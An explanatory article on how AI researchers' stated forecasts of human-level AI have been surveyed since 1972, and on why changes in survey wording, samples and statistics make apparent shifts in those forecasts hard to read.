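# How AI researchers' stated beliefs about human-level AI have shifted since the 1970s

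## What it takes to show that researchers changed their minds

Since 1972, pollsters have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will be able to do the work that people do, and what would follow. "Human-level AI" here means machines that match people across all or nearly all their work, though each group of pollsters defined the milestone in its own way. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys about when it would arrive. People usually quote each survey's result as a single year. When a new survey gives a different year from an old one, readers naturally conclude that researchers have changed their minds.

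The October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on which of two similar questions respondents answered. One was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to fill every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the survey was open for less than three weeks, which left respondents no time to change their minds. A gap that large between two questions makes it hard to take a smaller shift between surveys years apart as proof that researchers changed their minds.

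### What a timing survey collects

Someone with a view about when human-level AI will arrive usually spreads probability over many years, perhaps giving it a small chance within the decade, a larger one by the middle of the century, and some chance of never happening. A questionnaire can sample that spread at only a few points. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's answers. A person's 10% year and 50% year are the years in which their curve reaches those probabilities.

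*AI Timeline Surveys*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists three older polls in which participants gave a date for human-level AI without a probability. Nobody can now tell whether a participant meant the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving, the single most likely year, or a year by which they were fairly confident it would have arrived.

To see how separate answers can be combined into one, suppose that in 2020 five researchers estimate the probability that human-level AI will exist by each of four years.

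| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 2030 |
| Boris | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 2040 |
| Carla | 0% | 10% | 50% | 65% | 2050 |
| Dev | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 2090 |
| Emil | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2150 |
| Average of the five | 10% | 26% | 41% | 50% | 2060 |

The median of the five 50% years is Carla's, 2050, with two people giving earlier years and two giving later ones. The bottom row is an aggregate forecast, a single probability curve made by combining everyone's answers, here by averaging the probabilities in each column. It reaches 50% in 2060. The mean of the five 50% years is 2072, because Emil's 2150 pulls it up. All three years are correct summaries of the same answers. The gap between median and mean was wider in the 2012–13 poll that Müller and Bostrom described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*,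 where the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

The 10% year matters to anyone who has to prepare for human-level AI arriving early, but one person's answer can change it more easily. In the table, the aggregate reaches 10% in 2030 only because of Ana, and without her it would be zero that year.

People use "median" for both the middle respondent's answer and the year at which an averaged probability curve reaches 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls 2047 a median estimate in the second sense, which is also how the 2060 in the table was calculated. A reader could easily take it to mean that half the respondents named an earlier year, but there may be no middle respondent who gave 2047.

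### Dates and distances

The 50% year can be reported as a date or as a distance, the number of years from the survey to that date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, the date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, while the distance fell from 45 years to 38. A journalist could correctly write either that expectations had hardly changed or that researchers now thought human-level AI was seven years closer.

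If human-level AI is always 30 years away, as the old joke has it, the predicted date must slip by a year every year, from 2040 in a 2010 survey to 2050 in a 2020 survey. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a version of the joke on 95 dated predictions, mostly by individuals. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years after the year in which they were made, and called this weak evidence for the pattern. The evidence is even weaker than they thought, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column they had used to pick out experts actually recorded how each prediction had been reached. Armstrong then recounted by type of predictor. Among AI researchers, 27% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% fell more than 75 years ahead, so researchers did not consistently predict the same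 distance.

Forecasters could reasonably keep predicting human-level AI the same number of years away. Someone who thinks every year carries the same chance of a breakthrough, about 2.3%, would see an even chance of one within 30 years. If ten years pass without a breakthrough, the same reasoning still puts the even chance 30 years off. This applies more weakly to most people. Each year that passes without human-level AI rules out a date to which they had given some probability, so a person who learned nothing else should move the 50% year a little later. If the 50% year stays the same for six years, expectations have therefore moved slightly earlier, by an amount that depends on how much probability people had put on those six years.

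### Five ways for a headline figure to move

Suppose a pollster goes back in 2025 and repeats the invented survey. The published year could differ from the old one for any of these reasons:

- People revise their views. Carla sees new results and moves her 50% year from 2050 to 2040.
- The question changes. The pollster asks about occupations where the earlier survey asked about tasks, or lowers the bar from "every task" to "most tasks".
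- The pollster invites different people, say the authors at a different set of conferences, and they happen to hold earlier dates.
- Different people reply. Emil ignores the second invitation. Fay, who was on the list both times but skipped the first survey, replies this time, and she thinks exactly as Ana does. The five 50% years are now 2030, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2090, and the median drops from 2050 to 2040.
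- The arithmetic changes. The pollster used to report the median respondent and now reports the averaged curve, so 2050 becomes 2060.

The published forecast year for human-level AI can move for several reasons, and only one of them, researchers revising their views, is a change of belief. The other reasons can move the year even if every researcher would still give the same answer to the same question. These effects can also cancel out, so an unchanged year doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same.

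Surveys of AI researchers have differed in whom they asked and how the answers were combined. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in any of six venues, up from two in 2022. To check whether this affected the results, they looked separately at the 58% of respondents who had published in the original two venues and found very similar opinions. Zhang and colleagues combined the forecast curves from the 2016 survey in a different way, which moved the forecast date from 2061 to 2058 without any new answers.

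People who measure school performance have run into the same problem. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, appeared to show a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight gain among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) examined the result in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*. Education Week (1988) reported that the explanation was a change in the design of the test.

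Leaving the test alone has a drawback, which Andrew Ho describes in writing about the same programme. What pupils learn keeps changing, so a fixed test gradually stops measuring it. The problem is acute for surveys of AI researchers, because AI systems become able to do the tasks the surveys ask about. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire in their later ones, including any they might have judged already done. This keeps the answers comparable over time, but it means asking respondents to predict things that may already have happened.

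### Fresh samples and panels

Even when the wording, the invitation list and the arithmetic stay the same, it matters whether the same people answer. Most recurring AI surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a fresh sample the same questions each time. In a panel, the pollster goes back to the same people.

Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain the difference in terms of net and gross change. A repeated cross-section can reveal only the net change in a population, while a panel also reveals how many individuals moved and in which direction. If Ana moved her forecast from 2030 to 2150 and Emil moved his from 2150 to 2030, a fresh sample that mirrored the group would show no change, but a panel would show that both had changed their minds.

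The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has questioned the same people repeatedly since 2025, so its data can show individuals changing their minds. The example here concerns the size of AI's effects, not the date of human-level AI. Panel members rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) answered both in mid-2025 and about nine months later. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level, but 15% of the 264 raised their rating by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Surveying different people each time would have shown the small rise in the average but not how many individuals changed their ratings in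 each direction.

The conference-author surveys have one small panel on the date of human-level AI, and its result differs from that of the fresh sample. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed new conference authors and also wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016. The 50% year for human-level AI was 2058 among the 2016 respondents and 2060 among the new authors, which looks stable. But among the 49 people whose answers the researchers could match across both years, it moved from 2062 to 2076.

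The data are too weak to show that individual researchers had grown more sceptical and that newcomers with earlier dates had hidden the change. With 49 people, a shift of 14 years was not statistically significant. The new authors also answered an easier question, about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the panel kept the 2016 wording about every task. The easier milestone should have made the newcomers' date earlier, so the apparent stability may combine two movements that offset each other.

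Panels have weaknesses too. Pforr and Schröder (2016) point out in *Why Panel Surveys?* that people drop out, and not at random, and that answering once can affect how a person answers the next time. In the 2019 panel, 29% of the people who did not reply to the second invitation had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did reply. Researchers with first degrees in Asia tend to give much earlier dates, so the panel lost some of its more optimistic members.

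A long-running panel also becomes less representative of its field as people enter and leave. Pforr and Schröder recommend fresh samples for tracking the views of a whole population, and a fresh sample is also the better way to learn what AI researchers as a group now expect. But finding out whether events have changed informed people's minds requires a panel, because a field's average can move when many newcomers who expect human-level AI early join it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

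### What people say and what they believe

Even a perfect panel records only what people write down, which may differ from what they think if they are protecting their reputations. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a cynical explanation for predictions 15 to 25 years out, which is that the date is near enough for the predictor to earn credit for relevant work but too far off for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's current career. Funding could also encourage early predictions, since a field that expects results soon can more easily make its case to funders.

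Both pressures should affect public statements more than questionnaires, because researchers gain little by slightly misstating their views in one response among thousands. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) argues that people who expect early dates are more likely to announce them, and finds that survey medians are less than a decade later than public statements. It also describes a bias that questionnaires don't remove. Optimists about AI are more likely to go into the field, so researchers as a group can lean early even when they are sincere.

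A constant bias in researchers' answers doesn't distort the measured change between surveys. If every respondent in both surveys named a year five years earlier than the one they privately believed, the difference between the surveys would still be right. But the difference can be misleading if the social pressure on respondents changes. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. A researcher who had privately expected human-level AI by 2045, but had written 2060 to avoid looking credulous, could now write 2045 without embarrassment. Their stated forecast would have moved 15 years even though their private one hadn't changed. Nobody could distinguish this from a real change of mind using the published years alone.

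One partial remedy is to ask people about others' views. In 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that most of their fellow panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. A reader commenting on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that pollsters often use such third-person questions to get round people's wish to give a respectable answer. But the answer is then a forecast of colleagues' opinions, and a person may expect colleagues to be slow to admit that artificial general intelligence exists.

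Many respondents may also have no settled private belief to conceal. Only 7.6% of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues, who took the figure as reassurance that their sample was not full of people with a cause, said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The figure also suggests that many answers were worked out on the spot. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% chance 17 years ahead, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years ahead. Firm opinions should not depend that much on the form of the question. An average of rough guesses can still carry information, and if the guesses shift under identical wording, respondents' general impression of the field has probably shifted too, though that is a vaguer shift than the considered change of mind that headlines tend to report.

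## The 1972 poll and the thirty years without another

The earliest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972, and no other is known from before 2005. The only first-hand account is "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (*Nature*, 1973) by Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. The article covers the poll in one graph and three sentences.

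The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The graph has a line for each of four questions, which asked how many years would pass before there was a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level", before there was significant industrial spin-off, before AI contributed to the study of the brain, and before brain studies contributed to AI.

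The graph's line for adult human-level intelligence has five points, as Müller and Bostrom note in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The commonly quoted percentages come from a table in a 1973 conference paper, because the table is easier to read than the graph. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, grouped the table's figures into three bands.

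| Years until a computer shows adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The shares add to 101% because of rounding. Respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how confident they were in their answers.

Michie described the graph as a summary of "some of the results", so the poll may have included other questions about dates. The text also covers two questions that are not in the graph. On the first, most respondents thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. The second asked respondents to rate the risk of machines taking over human affairs.

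Very little else about the poll survives. Michie did not explain who chose the 67, how many people ignored the invitation, or how many respondents worked in AI rather than in related fields. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The article grew out of lectures at University College London in November 1972, but it does not connect the poll with the audience. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, four fewer than Michie. Michie wrote of "those replying" to the takeover question, which suggests that people skipped questions, and four of them probably skipped this one. With 63 respondents, the three bands hold roughly 17, 20 and 26 people.

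### One poll or two?

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) contains the table of percentages. A later database of AI predictions listed the table as a survey by Firschein and Coles, separate from Michie's poll. Grace concluded that this entry was an accidental duplicate of Michie's poll, and both AI Impacts and Muehlhauser treat the two as the same data. These judgments are not independent, since Grace was writing for AI Impacts and thanked Muehlhauser for suggesting the inquiry. But a duplicate is still the likelier explanation, because the forecasting study that Firschein and colleagues ran themselves had 41 participants and was about products.

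The researchers described their study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). They listed 21 machines that AI research might lead to and asked workshop participants to consider the list as if they were advising the board of an invented company on its first product line. In parallel, they questioned 41 AI experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

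The dates look bold. The study predicted prototypes of an automatic medical diagnostician in about 1980 and, by the same year, a game-playing machine that people could teach a new game as they would teach a human opponent. It predicted a robot tutor in the early 1980s that would interact with a pupil at nearly the level of a human teacher, and by the mid-1980s a typewriter that took dictation at normal speaking speed with no more errors than a human typist. Machines of the time could reliably transcribe 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time.

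These answers and Michie's poll together suggest that researchers could be optimistic about particular machines and cautious about human-level AI. These respondents expected a near-human tutor within about ten years, while nearly three-quarters of Michie's respondents put adult human-level intelligence more than 20 years away. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different people and methods. Firschein and colleagues thought machines were "still remote" from anything comparable to human thought, and warned that forecasters tend to overestimate the near future and underestimate the longer term.

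Answering all three rounds of the Delphi exercise took about five hours, and some experts who disliked the method replied half-heartedly. The organisers had wanted to weight answers by expertise, but participants rated their own, and most chose something like "moderately expert".

### The famous forecasts

The field's reputation for wild optimism comes mostly from a handful of individuals. Muehlhauser traced many of their statements to the original texts.

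| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972 to 1989 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do, within 20 years | By 1980 |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About the 1990s |
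| I. J. Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine, able to far surpass any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | The general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 |

Simon's sentence is usually dated to 1965, as in the online *Timeline of AI timelines*, which moves its deadline to 1985. It is also milder in context, because Simon went on to argue that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. It would pay to use machines where their edge was greatest and leave the rest to people, who would be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations. The later surveys' milestone, machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, is much more demanding.

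The 1970 Minsky quotation is less reliable. It comes from a Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Much later, Minsky said he had actually held a view he got from John McCarthy, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views too favorably. The quotation is best left out of any count, though Minsky's 1967 statement is genuine and optimistic.

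Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his forecast from 1978 to 1994, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years to 24. His three entries describe the machine slightly differently, but in each it would outdo people at science.

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", seems to have moved further. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, though this account is second-hand and dates from 1988. By 1974 McCarthy held that nobody could estimate when such a machine would be built, because conceptual breakthroughs would almost certainly have to come first. In 1977 he gave a journalist a range of "five to 500 years" and said it would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins needed first. Anyone who agreed with McCarthy in 1972 would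 have had trouble giving a number of years in the poll.

### Was the field as optimistic as its reputation?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that overconfident predictions are as old as AI itself. Grace argued that the 1972 poll doesn't fit this pattern, because its median respondent chose 50 years, whereas the medians in almost all later surveys were 30 to 40 years. The poll's 63 respondents also far outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database, so Grace reasoned that if the famous forecasters disagreed with the poll, they were the outliers.

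The median is the weakest part of this argument. The poll apparently offered nothing between 20 and 50 years, and Grace allowed that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up. If the 32% who chose 50 years had views spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014 instead of 2022. If most of them expected 25 years, the median would be 25, and the 1972 respondents would look much like those in later surveys. So the poll can't show that they were more cautious than their successors. It is better evidence that they weren't much more optimistic, because 42% chose more than 50 years, and rounding among the shorter options doesn't change that share.

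Some of the respondents worked only "close to" the field, and if they were more sceptical than the AI researchers, they would have shifted the results toward later dates. Michie published no breakdown that would show whether they were.

Public predictions from before 1980 were optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* covers six individual predictions from that period, and all of them put human-level AI sooner than the whole collection's median of 30 years away. If early predictors had been like later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would have done so only once in 64 times.

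This is compatible with the poll, since people who expect early dates are more likely to announce them. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move. But some prominent sceptics did speak out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

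Michie's respondents answered near the end of the peak of AI hype, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973. By then a 1966 US government report had found no useful machine translation in prospect, and the government had cancelled its funding for translation projects. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days. A poll in 1960 might have produced much earlier dates for human-level AI, in which case researchers' views would have shifted before anyone measured them. The reputation for overoptimism seems fair for several of the founders in the 1950s and 1960s, but unfair to the wider group that answered in 1972.

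### Funding under threat

When Michie's article appeared in February 1973, British AI research was in trouble. The mathematician James Lighthill had written a survey of the field that was extremely negative about AI's prospects, and Michie cited it as about to be published by the Science Research Council. The British government later ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. Michie, McCarthy and other critics of Lighthill debated the survey on BBC television.

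Michie therefore had a department to defend when he chose which results to print. Three of the four questions in the graph concern benefits to industry or science, which would have been useful to someone making a case for funding. This isn't evidence that he altered any answers, but it is a reason to wonder what else the questionnaire contained. The respondents' incentives are harder to judge. Worry about funding could have led researchers to give earlier dates, or later ones to sound sober. Michie didn't record the month of the poll, and many respondents may not have known what was in the report, which was still unpublished.

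There is better evidence that money affected what researchers were willing to say about the future that year. In June 1972 Michie brought ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence and related industries, to Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) studied the meeting's archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. The participants predicted risks from intelligent machines but also said it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. Powell argues that the second claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding.

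### Thirty years of volunteered predictions

After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In Muehlhauser's reading, even the boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter". Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. These attitudes may be why nobody ran another poll.

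The remaining evidence is predictions that people chose to publish. The best-known collection is the set of 95 that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012. They measured how far ahead experts predicted, and compared the predictions whose dates had passed with the whole collection. The time horizons were similar in both, so they inferred that recent predictions were probably flawed in the same ways as the failed ones.

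AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people make predictions, one for 10 years ahead, one for 20 and one for 30. By the end of 2010 six of the nine dates have passed, three from 10-year predictions, two from 20-year predictions and one from a 30-year prediction. Short-range predictions are therefore overrepresented among the failures, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If the failures still resemble the full collection, newer predictions must be shorter-range than older ones, and the old failures are a poor guide to them. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, the two groups looked very similar. The database has too few older predictions to settle the question, since most date from the last decade or two.

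The deeper problem is how predictions got into the collection. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in one version of it and found that 46 came from three groups:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971
- 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done the searching. The institute had ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews, so people with other contacts, in machine learning for instance, might have assembled a quite different set.

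Unlike a poll, a collection of published predictions can count one person several times, and it leaves out anyone who never published a forecast. For 1971 to 1992, this collection's record of expert opinion on human-level AI consists of three forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three make much the same calculation, extending the growth in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

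## The small polls of 2005 to 2013

Polling resumed in 2005, and by 2013 people had run at least nine polls or rounds of interviews about human-level AI. Most pollsters questioned the attendees of a particular meeting, and the meetings attracted very different people.

The 2005 poll was part of a broader study. In *Survey of NBIC Applications*, Bainbridge (2005), who worked at the US National Science Foundation, listed 76 possible results of combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on the subject when each result would arrive and how beneficial it would be, from 0 to 10. Their median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, the latest date for any item. They rated the benefit at 5.6, compared with 9.2 for the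 means to provide enough food, clean air and clean water.

According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* (2014), few of the 26 respondents worked in AI. They expected that by 2025 many people would carry an AI adviser that understood their emotions. The studies of the early 1970s showed the same contrast between expectations for particular machines and for human-level AI, but in separate groups, whereas these 26 people held both views.

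In July 2006 Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that launched AI as a field. One aim of the conference, known as AI@50, was to project where AI was going (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Over three days the organisers put 39 multiple-choice questions to the audience, who answered on wireless voting devices. On the first day they asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The wording echoes the original project's proposal, which conjectured that such a machine was possible in principle. Of the 123 voters, 23 said within 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never.

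The same audience looked much less sceptical when the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 said within 50 years and only 19 said never. The answers to the two questions need not conflict, since understanding comes before building and fewer people voted on this one. Voters may also have read "every other aspect" in the other question as asking about consciousness, a possibility that AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) credits to Muehlhauser.

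Muehlhauser also thought that many of the voters were probably students, whereas Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, called them a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Both descriptions are partly right, because the audience included every living participant in the 1956 project as well as graduate students funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

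In August 2007 Bruce Klein, then of the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" The 888 responses had a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. This was by far the largest poll of the period, but nobody knows who the respondents were. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes it as one "in which a guy with a blog polls his readers".

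### Meetings about general intelligence

A small minority of AI researchers wanted to pursue human-level AI directly. They called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), without agreeing on a definition, and held their own conferences. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at one of these, AGI-09, held in Washington in March 2009. Of the 21, 17 were active in AI research. The median year by which participants gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone was 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exam, 2040 for passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality science.

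Participants disagreed about the order of these milestones. One argued that the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because the machine would also have to fake human failings. Others asked what the test involved, and according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the pollsters told them to imagine an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test. Participants who didn't ask may have had the easier version in mind.

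The pollsters also asked what would happen if governments or companies spent an extra $100 billion a year on AGI research. Most participants thought it would change the dates by only a few years. Goertzel and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants were sincere, since they stood to receive the money.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses collected at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. The survey used a strict definition of human-level AI, a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080. Respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson computer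 would beat the human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

Later in 2011 the writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants in the AGI-11 conference to ask when AGI "(however I define it)" would arrive, offering bands of years as answers. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half of those who replied chose "before 2030", so the median fell in the next band, 2030 to 2049, probably near its start. Respondents could define AGI for themselves, so they could choose a definition that was easy to meet.

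Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI. These interviews were also a source for the collection of published predictions. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that political and economic conditions stayed favourable. AI Impacts notes that only 20 of them gave full figures. The median year by which they gave a 50% chance of such AI was 2035, the earliest of any poll in this period that asked for probabilities. The question's narrow scope contributed to this early date, since a machine could be good at all four subjects and still be unable to do much other work.

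| Who answered | Answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Result where nobody asked for probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology experts, 2005 | 26 | | | | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 audience, 2006 | 123 | | | | 81% said after 2056 or never |
| Klein's online poll, 2007 | 888 | | | | Median 2030 to 2050 |
| AGI-09 participants, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | |
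| Winter Intelligence participants, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | |
| AGI-11 participants, 2011 | 60 | | | | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 2011–12 | 20 of 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 | |

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted to poll more than one small, specific group. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they explain that they avoided "human-level" because it provokes resistance, and "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because people associate them with particular camps. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most professions "at least as well as a typical human".

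Müller and Bostrom's definition sets a much lower bar than the later surveys of conference authors, which used the same name for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and still be unable to do a large minority of jobs. They later conceded that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

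Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress would be easy
- participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
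- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
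| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The abstract gives "around 2040-2050" for a 50% chance of human-level AI and 2075 for a 90% chance. The combined median for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's and at least eight years earlier than any other group's. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Respondents also tend to pick round years, which probably explains why the combined median was 2040 and not a year between the groups' medians.

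Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied 115 of the answers. Of the people they invited from those meetings, 58% replied, compared with 16% of those on the other two lists. A writer at the blog Slate Star Codex later noted that the poll had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences". Müller and Bostrom counted a reply from someone in more than one group once for each group, so fewer than 170 people answered.

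The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven respondents did so for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. Counting those 28 as later than any date would push the median 90% year beyond 2075. In an earlier question, about 18% of respondents, or some 30 people, agreed that no research method would ever contribute to such a machine. Since only seven ticked "never" for the 50% year, most of those 30 must have given a year or left the question blank.

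Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the idea confused would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI who had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the list of most cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Of the three who did, the two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group did, and the one from Thessaloniki gave a year later than that group's median but earlier than its mean.

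Müller and Bostrom cautioned that the numbers were small, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that sceptics were less likely to reply. Three answers could hardly confirm that worry or rule it out. The other 25 people still didn't reply, and anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would be among them. The questions avoided loaded terms, but the invitation may also have put off some sceptics by saying that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*.

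Because of a copying error, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the combined figures of 2022, 2040 and 2075 as those of the most cited authors. These authors therefore appear to agree with the AGI conference participants about the 50% year, when they put it ten years later, at 2050.

### How much the audience matters

The predicted dates correlate closely with who was asked. People at AGI conferences gave human-level AI a 50% chance by around 2040, or sooner in the loosely worded AGI-11 poll, and Kruel's interviewees said 2035. Bainbridge's technologists said 2085, and four in five AI@50 voters said it would take more than 50 years or never happen.

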